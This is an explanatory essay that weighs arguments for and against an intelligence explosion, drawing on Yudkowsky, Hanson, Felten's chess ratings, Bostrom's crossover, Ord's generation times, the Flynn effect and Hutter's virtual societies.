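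Both critics object that the world economy has not grown in a straight line. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, following the rule *X*(*t* + 1) = *aX*(*t*) with *a* greater than 1. Yudkowsky thinks a glance at world GDP refutes this, and Crivello adds that output per person has also risen exponentially, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. One of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system is personal investing, and savings that earn a fixed rate of return grow exponentially.

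Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly, though he blames bureaucracy and accepts that physics may be running out of things to find. The economy can grow exponentially while science advances linearly, because GDP measures money rather than scientific understanding. Nobody has a unit for understanding physics, and Chollet relies on a general impression of how much each half-century achieved. Measurements of how much research each advance takes are a better test than either man's impression.

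### Intel and the rest of the economy

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam supports this view with the example of companies. He calls corporations entities of "vastly greater than human intelligence" that already work on improving themselves. His favourite example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores work on the next processors, yet the doubling time in Moore's law has stayed roughly constant. In an earlier 2010 piece, Naam wrote that the percentage growth of Intel and Google was slowing as they got larger. He attributed this to negative feedback counteracting the positive feedback.

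Naam also calculates what would happen if designing a mind of intelligence *I* took an amount of work proportional to *I*², and a team built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until the total came to a doubling. In an earlier version, which the essayist Gwern quotes, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. That version cannot be right, because by the same rule the human team could not have built an AI more intelligent than itself.

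The corrected figures hold if each generation has the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch, but engineers usually improve an existing design. If each generation builds on the work of the last, *I*² grows at a rate proportional to *I*, so *I* rises at a constant rate and never reaches a ceiling. This is still not an explosion, but growth would be exponential if the work needed were proportional to *I* instead of *I*², and faster than exponential if the work rose more slowly than *I*.

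So the result depends on the exponent, and Naam takes his from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size. He gives protein folding as an example of a problem that stayed hard despite decades of growth in computing power. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins by learning from examples, without simulating every atom. Problems that are intractable by one method can be solved by another, and nobody knows which exponent applies to designing minds. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a chain of uncertain factors.

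The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, extends Naam's argument from companies to the whole economy. Intel depends on miners, power stations, universities and many other suppliers, and contributes only modestly to the system that makes its tools. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better machines. Even if they were, he argues, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can. He accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped in the past, but thinks recent trends in growth and hardware give some reason to doubt that it will jump again.

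Yudkowsky answers that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially and did not run out of wheat in 1200. He also imagines an AI that could design proteins, build its own molecular machinery and do without most of the human economy. But such an AI would already be far more capable than people, so the example does not show how an AI could become that capable while it still depended on people for chips and electricity. Vinding's argument is strongest at this early stage. Naam's version is weaker. He says the first AI smarter than a person would be no match for the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it, but its owners would probably run more than one copy.

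Organisations can also be a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electrification took 40 years to show up in productivity, because factories had to change their whole layout before they gained much from electric motors. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades for similar reasons. They allow that these effects could be large, since *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. An AI system might help to redesign the workplace around it, which an electric motor could not do, so the 40 years that electrification took may be a poor guide to AI.

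### What chess ratings show

The computer scientist Ed Felten looked for a case in which both the resources and the results can be measured. In the second of four sceptical posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plots the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

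Felten then supposes that designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. He finds such diminishing returns very plausible, but says that nobody can be certain. His argument gives a reason to doubt Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

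Some readers objected that the straight line came from the rating system. Chess uses Elo ratings, under which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points. In the third post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten concedes that one could instead use a scale he calls ExpElo, which raises a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. The ratio between two players' ExpElo ratings gives exactly the same prediction as the difference between their Elo ratings, but on the ExpElo scale the same history is an exponential curve. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before this debate and divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide. One reader replied that games only show which player is better, so any number attached to the difference is arbitrary. Felten said this was arguably correct for chess.

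The objection is right about the shape of the line, but some of the evidence holds on either scale. Felten puts the growth at about 50 Elo points a year, so each year's best program would have scored about 57% against the previous year's best. That margin stayed much the same for three decades instead of widening. Performance also grew much more slowly than computing power, even on ExpElo, the scale that favours an explosion. At the usual pace of a doubling every 18 months, computing power grew about a million-fold in 30 years, while ExpElo grew 5,000- to 6,000-fold, partly because of better algorithms.

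Neither scale measures how much a better machine shortens the work of designing the next one, which is what matters most for self-improvement. The history of chess programs shows diminishing returns from more computing power. But chess programs did not design their successors, so their history cannot show what the reinvestment factor would be for machines that do.

Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600. In 2018 the program Stockfish was rated around 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps 3500, so Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years. Stockfish 15 later reached about 3620 on another rating list, though ratings from different lists are hard to compare. It is unclear whether machine design has a similar ceiling, or how far above present machines it would be.

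The fourth post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, turns to tasks such as recognising images, where researchers can count mistakes. It models a program whose error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays the same. The program adds nothing until it beats people. Its value then rises sharply and soon levels off, because few mistakes remain. Over a long period, this looks like a single step up. Felten admits that the model ignores whether solving one task makes others easier, which is the feedback an explosion would depend on.

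Felten also thought that believers in a singularity had to explain why it had not happened already. He promised to return to this, but did not do so in any of the four posts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano partly answered the question in a comment under the first post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Felten had written there that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially, and Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to 70. On these figures, civilisation's feedback loop did speed up for most of history, and world output has grown at a roughly steady rate only since about 1950. Christiano expected growth to slow eventually, but thought it an open question whether it could first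 reach 10% or 100% a year.

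## The view that better tools do not amount to a takeoff

Civilisation's feedback loop consists of many smaller loops, in which particular people build tools that help them build better tools. Engelbart set up one of these loops on purpose, and it did not take off. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about why. Both thought that tools like his fall short of a takeoff, but they gave different reasons and drew different conclusions about AI.

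### A team that built tools to improve its tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in private until it can "take over the world". In his terms, one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a cycle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

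Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, long before most people had any of them. According to Hanson, Engelbart understood that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and he led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. He never suggested that the team might take over the world, but if a short cycle of improvements in computer tools could set off a takeoff, his laboratory was a good place for it to happen.

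Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson says the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He doubts that the team lacked only a few key ideas, or that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asks why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to improve itself and overtake the world if UberTool could not.

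One laboratory is not much evidence, and this one lost its funding, so it is hard to know whether the loop stalled because the tools helped too little or because the money ran out. A team whose output kept doubling, though, would probably have found other backers. Hanson's explanation fits the later history of the mouse and hypertext, which many companies and millions of users improved over the following decades. It also does not count against Tyler's position. Civilisation has the large community that Engelbart lacked, so one team's failure does not rule out an intelligence explosion in civilisation as a whole.

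### Why a mouse is not "recursive enough"

Yudkowsky answered that the feedback loop was too weak, because people design tools with their brains and a computer mouse doesn't change the brain. He imagined a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. The loop would then have been stronger, because each click would have made Engelbart better at designing the next mouse.

Yudkowsky arranged the causes of human achievement in five levels. The first is evolution, which produced the brain, followed by the brain's own algorithms, methods such as science, knowledge such as how gravity works, and particular problems such as building a bridge. A change at an early level affects the levels that depend on it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky adds that people have had compound returns from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use those returns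 to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms their neurons run. He expects an AI to be able to do all three.

During the exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage at various problems. Hanson asked whether he thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky agreed that the gain was far larger for some problems, such as integrals with no exact solution. But he said that only "reinvestable improvement" counts, meaning improvement that goes into better tools, which people can then use to make still better ones, and that office work did not qualify. He also doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor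 from the 1970s that doesn't require one.

In the Einstein comparison, a physicist's laptop may do some calculations millions of times faster than a person with a pen, but most of that gain goes into physics and very little into better laptops. A physicist's abilities could therefore grow enormously while the reinvestment factor, *k*, stayed small. Still, Yudkowsky did not really answer the second half of Hanson's question. His 10% was a guess, though he meant it to be generous, and his argument fits office workers better than chip designers, who could not lay out a modern processor by hand.

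He suspected that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a tool can help with. Suppose a designer expects a word processor to make a writer 20% more productive, but struggling with the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of the work as the designer believes. The real gain is then 2%, because most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens unseen in the brain. Licklider's record of his own working hours is evidence against this view, since most of his time went on preparation that a machine might have done. But handing that work over would have helped him only once, because a better assistant of the same kind would then have had no clerical work left to remove.

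Even a large productivity gain inside Engelbart's laboratory would have had little effect on the progress of computing, because the team depended on other people for its chips, its electricity and most of its ideas. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its productivity speeds up the total by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a gain of this size is easily lost among the ordinary inefficiencies of research. He and Hanson nearly agree on this, since both say most of what a tool needs comes from outside the team that builds it. They differ over AI, because Yudkowsky thought a program could take over more and more of the outsiders' intellectual work, while Hanson did not see why AIs should build up a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

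The argument about outside inputs does not work against Tyler, because civilisation as a whole makes all the progress it uses. That leaves only the argument about unchanged brains, which Hanson questioned too. He pointed out that each new thing people learn to change makes it easier to improve everything else, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Yudkowsky's own account of history gives this some support. He thought farming led to trade, then to records of debts and so to writing, and that it also fed cities where some people could spend their lives thinking about one subject. The pace of history "picked up enormously" as a result, although brains were much the same.

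So progress can accelerate without any change to the brain. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity is in a "FOOM", slang in this debate for a sudden takeoff, relative to the rest of the biosphere, but he suggested keeping the word for things that go very fast "relative to *you*". In practice this is the third meaning of "explosion", a change too fast for people to respond to, and it depends more on how fast the loop runs than on whether it runs through tools or brains.

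### The arithmetic of reinvestment

The reinvestment factor makes it possible to say how strong a loop has to be. Suppose that an improvement adds one unit of capability, and that each unit gained in one round yields *k* units in the next. After *n* rounds the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹.

If *k* is below 1, each term is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) however many rounds follow.

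Yudkowsky illustrated this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes the programs it translates run faster. Running the compiler on its own code normally helps only once, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the original, only sooner. But if the compiler normally ran out of time before trying every possible optimisation, a faster version would try more of them in the same time and find some that the first version missed.

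If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and *k* is 0.2, the second pass adds 4% of the original speed and the third adds 0.8%. The compiler's speed rises from 1 to 1.2, then 1.24, then 1.248. With further passes it approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

The outcome is very different once *k* reaches 1. The table counts the first gain as one unit and as the first round.

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | In the long run |
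| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | stops at 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | stops at 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows in a straight line |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | grows exponentially |
| 2 | 1,023 | about 1.1 quadrillion | grows exponentially, and much faster |

After ten rounds, someone comparing the totals for *k* = 0.9 and *k* = 1.1 might not see that the two processes differ in kind. After fifty, the total for 0.9 has almost stopped growing, and the total for 1.1 is more than a hundred times as large. A *k* below 1 can still produce a large total. At 0.99 the ceiling is 100 times the first gain, so a loop could transform a society even though its gains eventually shrink toward zero.

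Physicists can measure *k* for uranium because every fission is much like the last. Inventions differ, and nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky acknowledged that *k* for a self-improving system could only be a rough average over many different steps. It might also fall as the easier improvements run out, so the series in the table helps show what matters but is not a forecast.

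In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program whose loop of self-improvement was more closed than any human team's. It used rules of thumb to design things such as microchip circuits and fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it had other rules for improving its rules, including the improvement rules themselves. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. But it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that solves many problems at once. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found plausible.

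Whoever was right about the cause, EURISKO is a problem for the argument from unchanged brains. It could change its own reasoning rules, which no human can do, and its *k* was still below 1. A system's ability to rewrite itself is therefore not enough for a takeoff, and nobody has yet shown that it is necessary.

### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky tried to define a strong loop more precisely by comparing it with savings. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year. Their cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth. Someone else has $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding grows exponentially at 4% a year. One could test which kind of saver a person is by giving them $10,000 and seeing whether their future earnings rise in proportion.

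Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Moore's law, because Tyler kept telling him that it was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. Suppose that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 that were sealed so that they could not learn how they were built. He guessed that computing power would still double at about the same rate, perhaps every 19 months with the older computers or every 17 with the newer ones, instead of every 18. But if the engineers were programs running on the chips, a chip six doublings more advanced would make them work 64 times as fast.

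Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" to mean both a loop in which each thing helps the next and growth that accelerates, and the first need not produce the second. He also asked where to draw the line between a slight effect and a "tremendous" one. Yudkowsky did not give a figure, but his own guess can be used to estimate a range. Ten years of doublings every 18 months would make computers about 100 times as powerful. If that only shortened the doubling time from 18 months to 17, each doubling of computing power would speed up chip research by less than 1%. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, each doubling would speed it up by 100%. Real research could fall anywhere between the two, so "not recursive enough" is a matter of degree.

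The guess is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him. Engineers also use computers to check their designs, and a chip with many more transistors takes much more checking. A computer ten years out of date might therefore be unable to do the job, even if one from ten years ahead would help only a little. In that case, Tyler would be right that nobody can design modern chips without computers, and Yudkowsky could still be right that better computers would not speed up Moore's law much.

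### Who does the improving

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers another way to separate a tool from a takeoff, by looking at who does the work. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. The result is the rate at which its intelligence rises:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

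The data scientist Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the effort as *O* = α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and β is everyone else's. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, because the easy improvements go first, growth settles to a constant amount per year. The equation does not determine which will happen. Benthall notes that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance.

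Crossover is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. In Benthall's notation, this happens when α*I* becomes larger than β. The researcher Katja Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary tool is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its own staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working hours, the company saves about 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

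Further improvements to search would save Google's staff little time, because even an instant search engine could save no more than the 0.5% of their time that they spend searching. Grace imagines that Google also drove its employees' cars, arranged their meals and organised their thoughts, and then made all of these services 10% better at once. The staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and she would then say that Google had reached crossover. A tool has to do most of its makers' work to reach crossover, however good it is at a small part of that work.

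Whether people with tools have passed crossover depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the tools, people supply most of the effort from outside, and crossover has not happened. If the system is the whole of civilisation, as Tyler says, nobody is outside it, so β is zero and civilisation has been past crossover from the beginning. The test is therefore informative only when applied to something smaller than the world, such as a company or an AI system, and the tools people use then count on the human side.

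Bostrom considered better organisations and networks as a route to superintelligence. He thought that people already put vast effort into improving them, and that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps no more than a couple of percent a year. He could imagine a sudden improvement, but found it hard to see how it could lead to anything faster than a slow takeoff, because organisations run by people have to work at human speed.

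Benthall argues that an AI would face similar limits. He focuses on prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, and lists four ways for a system to get better at it. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can choose better starting assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to do this except by learning from data. Finally, it can get better data, but it has to gather that from the world. Benthall concludes that an AI could not bring about an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software, and that it would need faster hardware and better data from outside.

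If Benthall is right, an AI is more like the physicist with the laptop than Yudkowsky supposes, because both depend on chip factories and experiments. But while he shows that the first two kinds of improvement have a ceiling, he doesn't show how close present systems are to it. A program that used its hardware very inefficiently could improve a great deal before needing a better chip.

### How long each round takes

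So far *k* has measured growth per round, whether a round takes a second or a century. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the length of a round, or generation time, as a neglected quantity that determines which kinds of growth are possible.

Ord distinguishes exponential growth from two faster kinds. Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that rises without limit, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. Some super-exponential growth is also singular, which means that it passes every finite level before a particular date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Growth is exponential if d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*, and singular if it is proportional to *A*², as in the series of ever-shorter doublings that all fit into 40 years. If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth is super-exponential but not singular, so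 *A* stays finite at every date.

Economists' models show why AI might move from one class to another when ordinary tools do not. In the version Ord describes, the rate at which technology (*A*) improves is proportional to *L*ᵃ*A*¹⁻ᵇ, where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *a* is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way, and *b* is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent on *A* is therefore below 1, so technology cannot grow even exponentially if the number of human researchers is fixed. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the model, suggested that technology has grown exponentially because the population did.

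When AIs do the research, better technology supplies more labour. *L* becomes the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *a* − *b*. If *a* were 0.8 and *b* were 0.5, to use invented figures, the exponent would be 0.5 with a fixed human workforce, and technology would grow with the square of time. With AI researchers the exponent would be 1.3, and technology in the model would become infinite in a finite time. This contrast is perhaps the clearest statement of the difference between a tool and a takeoff. AI researchers do not guarantee a takeoff, however, because the exponent stays below 1 if *b* is larger than *a*.

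Equations of this kind assume that every gain feeds back at once. Real feedback happens in rounds, which makes singular growth much harder to reach. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however fast the gains grow. For example, adding *A*² in every round gives double-exponential growth but no vertical asymptote.

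Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. This is possible if each round takes half as long as the last, like the doublings that fit into 40 years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote. If rounds shorten fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and Ord shows that even adding the same fixed amount each time is enough for singular growth.

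Nobody expects generation times to fall to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of AI loops that take decades (replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips), months (improving the main training of a model) and seconds (rewriting the software around it). The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly. If rounds cannot get any shorter and each still adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, perhaps at a very fast rate.

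Ord writes about AI, so applying his conditions to people with tools is an inference. For people, a full round of improvement includes training scientists, which takes about twenty years of school and university, and building factories, which takes several years. Laptops haven't shortened either by much. Only about six rounds of twenty years fit between 1905 and 2026. If the generation time can't fall far below twenty years, singular growth is impossible for people with tools, however useful the tools are.

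Some rounds of improvement take much less time than a human generation. Scientists can learn to use a new program in a week and start writing a better one with it. These short rounds overlap with the longer ones and make them more productive. But like the AI loops that take seconds, they improve one part of the process. The speed of human thought, the length of experiments and the supply of trained people stay much the same.

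Super-exponential growth is also possible with a long generation time, provided that each generation brings a larger percentage increase than the last. Christiano's population figures show that this has happened before, because doubling times fell. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes later. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept climbing in that way, growth would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity in a finite time.

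Growth can also become too fast for people to cope with while the shape of its curve stays the same. Ord points out that if AI research went ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. A better tool could in principle cause such a speedup even if it did nothing to help build the next one, but it would have to arrive suddenly. If computers had taken over all the preparatory work that Licklider recorded, researchers would be almost seven times as fast as they were in 1960. Spread over the years since, that is a gain of about 3% a year.

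## Which humans, with which tools, should be the baseline

Researchers who work almost seven times as fast as researchers did in 1960 have gained a great deal relative to 1960, but nothing relative to colleagues with the same tools. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's graph of a takeoff has a horizontal line for the human baseline, meaning what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technological aids "currently available in developed countries". In 2014, those aids included search engines but no chatbot that could write a program or check a proof.

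A higher line, the civilisation baseline, marks the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, also as it stood in 2014. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, describes machine intelligence on Bostrom's graph passing the human baseline, then crossover, then the civilisation baseline, and finally reaching "strong superintelligence", far above them. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if the climb from the human baseline to superintelligence took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Moving the lines therefore changes how long a takeoff lasts, even if the machine's progress stays the same.

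### Flat lines or rising lines

Readers in the group, which grew out of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), disagreed about whether the lines should be flat. One pointed out that civilisation might improve too, through better technology, better institutions or enhanced brains. Crossover would then move up, because an AI would have to do more to outweigh everyone else's work on improving it, but the level for strong superintelligence would stay the same, since Bostrom had tied it to 2014. An AI could therefore reach strong superintelligence before crossover.

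Another reader replied that all the lines should rise, because Bostrom's baseline includes the tools of the day, which keep improving. People would also come to take their tools for granted and expect more of anything they called superintelligent. In a slow takeoff, a team of people with good AI tools might reach strong superintelligence by 2014 standards without anyone calling it that.

The first reader was applying Bostrom's definition, while the second was mostly predicting how people would use the word. Either usage can work if people say which they mean. The baseline for crossover is less open to choice, because crossover depends on what everyone else contributes at the time, so the threshold rises when they become more productive. Another commenter added that AI might also speed up the rest of the economy, which would push crossover further away.

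An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose an AI starts at one eighth of the human baseline and doubles in capability every year. It reaches a fixed baseline after three years. If the baseline instead doubles every four years, it will have risen by about 68% by then, and the AI will catch up after four years, when 2^(*t* − 3) = 2^(*t*/4). If the baseline doubles every two years, the AI will need six years, and if it doubles every year, the AI will never catch up.

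Now suppose that superintelligence means 1,024 times the human baseline, which is ten more doublings.

| How the lines move | AI reaches human level | AI reaches superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay fixed | 3 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| Both double every four years | 4 years | 17⅓ years | 13⅓ years |
| Only the human baseline rises | 4 years | 13 years | 9 years |

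The AI improves in the same way in all three rows. The example also assumes that intelligence comes in units that can double, which is doubtful. One reader asked whether a computer that can work out twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or only a little smarter because it can forecast the weather just a few days further ahead.

A baseline that rises as people's tools improve causes a further problem once those tools include AI. The representative adult can then copy the AI's answer to a question, so the AI can match this person but never do better, unless people misuse it or ignore good advice. Fixing the tools at a given date in the definition avoids this. One can then ask whether a system outperforms an adult with the tools of 2014, even if no adult still works with only those tools.

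Better tools could also change how fast a takeoff seems to the people living through it. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to days would leave people little time to deliberate. One reader expected that people in fifty years' time would be able to deliberate substantially more in two days, because they would have better ways to pool information and discuss it. If "explosion" means a change too fast for people to respond to, the relevant baseline is what people can do at the time with all their tools.

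### Einstein against four baselines

Comparing Einstein with a physicist who has a laptop requires choosing which year to use and whether to count tools. The table shows how the physicist with the laptop does against each of the four resulting baselines.

| Baseline | Who that is | How the physicist with a laptop compares | Which tools count as a gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, 1905 | Einstein without pen, books or friends | Far ahead at calculation and looking things up | All of them, including the pen |
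| Aided, 1905 | Einstein with his pen, journals and Besso | Still far ahead at both, perhaps behind at finding new principles | Those that people have invented or improved since 1905 |
| Unaided, today | A physicist without laptop, paper or books | Far ahead at both | All of them, including the pen |
| Aided, today | A typical physicist with a laptop | Level | Only those that most physicists do not have |

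Suppose a person's brain alone can achieve *A*, and the tools of the day multiply this by *T*, so the person achieves *A* × *T*. Compared with a fixed, unaided baseline of *A*, the gain is a factor of *T*, which was already above 1 when Sumerian scribes wrote down grain accounts. By this measure, writing itself counts as a gain in intelligence and Einstein had an amplified mind as soon as he picked up a pen, which Tyler would accept.

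The gain over a moving, aided baseline is (*A* × *T*)/(*A* × *T*), which is always 1. A laptop gives a physicist no gain once every physicist has one, and neither would a device that made everyone a thousand times better at physics. Someone who gets a tool early is ahead only until everyone else has it. This baseline rules out an explosion through tools by definition, whereas the unaided one makes it easy to say that intelligence has been growing since the invention of writing.

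The size of the gain is more of an empirical question if the baseline is a human with the tools of a fixed year. Compared with Einstein and the tools of 1905, the gain is today's *T* divided by the *T* of 1905, which could be large or small. The choice of year affects the size of the gain but not how fast it grows. If *T* doubles every 20 years, so does the gain, whether the baseline year is 1905 or 1960. People can therefore debate whether progress is exponential without agreeing on a year, as long as each of them keeps to one.

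They do need to agree on a task, because no single *T* covers everything a physicist does. In arithmetic, a laptop beats even the civilisation baseline of 1905. If the roughly 1.7 billion people then alive had each done one sum every ten seconds, they would have needed about ten minutes to match one second of work by a laptop doing 100 billion operations a second. That doesn't make the laptop's owner a better physicist than all the physicists of 1905 put together. *T* may be close to 1 for choosing which problem to work on.

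### How IQ tests hide a rising average

The baseline for unaided humans also moves, because people learn. The makers of IQ tests, for example, update their baseline deliberately. Every so often they give a new test to a fresh sample of people and set the average score at 100, so a score of 100 means average for the time.

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the scores of Americans who had taken both an older and a newer IQ test. They did better on the older one, because its makers had set the average using an earlier, lower-scoring sample. Flynn calculated that the average American had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries and named the rise in scores since the early twentieth century the Flynn effect. At that rate, scores would rise 30 points in a century, so an average person today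 would score about 130 by the standards of a hundred years ago, and an average person from that time would score about 70 by today's.

A score of 70 is around the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that half the population had been near or below that level in Einstein's day, so he looked at which skills had improved. The gains were large on tests in which people complete abstract patterns or say what two things have in common, but much smaller on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases, which he called putting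 on "scientific spectacles". He thought their brains had no more inborn potential than those of earlier generations.

On Flynn's interpretation, much of the rise in IQ scores is cognitive amplification that people carry in their heads. They got it from teachers and books, but it shows up in tests they take without help. Similarly, a physicist without a laptop still knows quantum mechanics, most of which nobody knew in 1905. A baseline of unaided human performance therefore also needs a date, because it depends on what people have learned as well as on their brains.

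The Flynn effect is poor evidence for an explosion. American IQ scores rose by about the same number of points each decade. Gains have also stopped or reversed in some countries, including Norway, where scores fell among men born after the mid-1970s.

### What people inside and outside an explosion would notice

If the baseline rises with everything around it, the people taking part in an explosion might not notice it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds that run on faster and faster computers. If the computers speed up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change. They still need the same number of their own days to write a book. If they can see the physical world outside, everything there seems to slow down, but the people look no less intelligent.

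Biological people watching from outside can record what happens in the virtual society and play it back slowly, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually they can't record everything and have to rely on rough statistics. Hutter adds that a society with good reasons to save memory would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so the outsiders might stop recognising what they see as intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither the outsiders nor the members of the virtual society experience one.

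Hutter's answer depends on separating speed from intelligence. A mind that does the same things twice as fast may not be more intelligent, though it would seem so to anyone competing with it. Speeding up only the mind gives it more time to think about each observation. If only its surroundings speed up, it gets more information for each decision but has less time to reason about it. Hutter compares this with having colleagues who reply faster. A laptop has much the same effect for a physicist, who gets answers sooner but thinks no faster. Hutter expects a limit to how much information such a mind can usefully process, or even search through.

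People who have lived through the past century are in some ways like Hutter's insiders. Their tools, surroundings and expectations changed together, so the feeling that life is carrying on as normal is weak evidence against an explosion. But not everything changed at the same rate. Children still take about as long to grow up, and people can compare their progress with the calendar and with records of earlier times, which gives them an external clock that Hutter's insiders lack. If the number of discoveries per year had risen tenfold, historians could find out, even if nobody had felt it.

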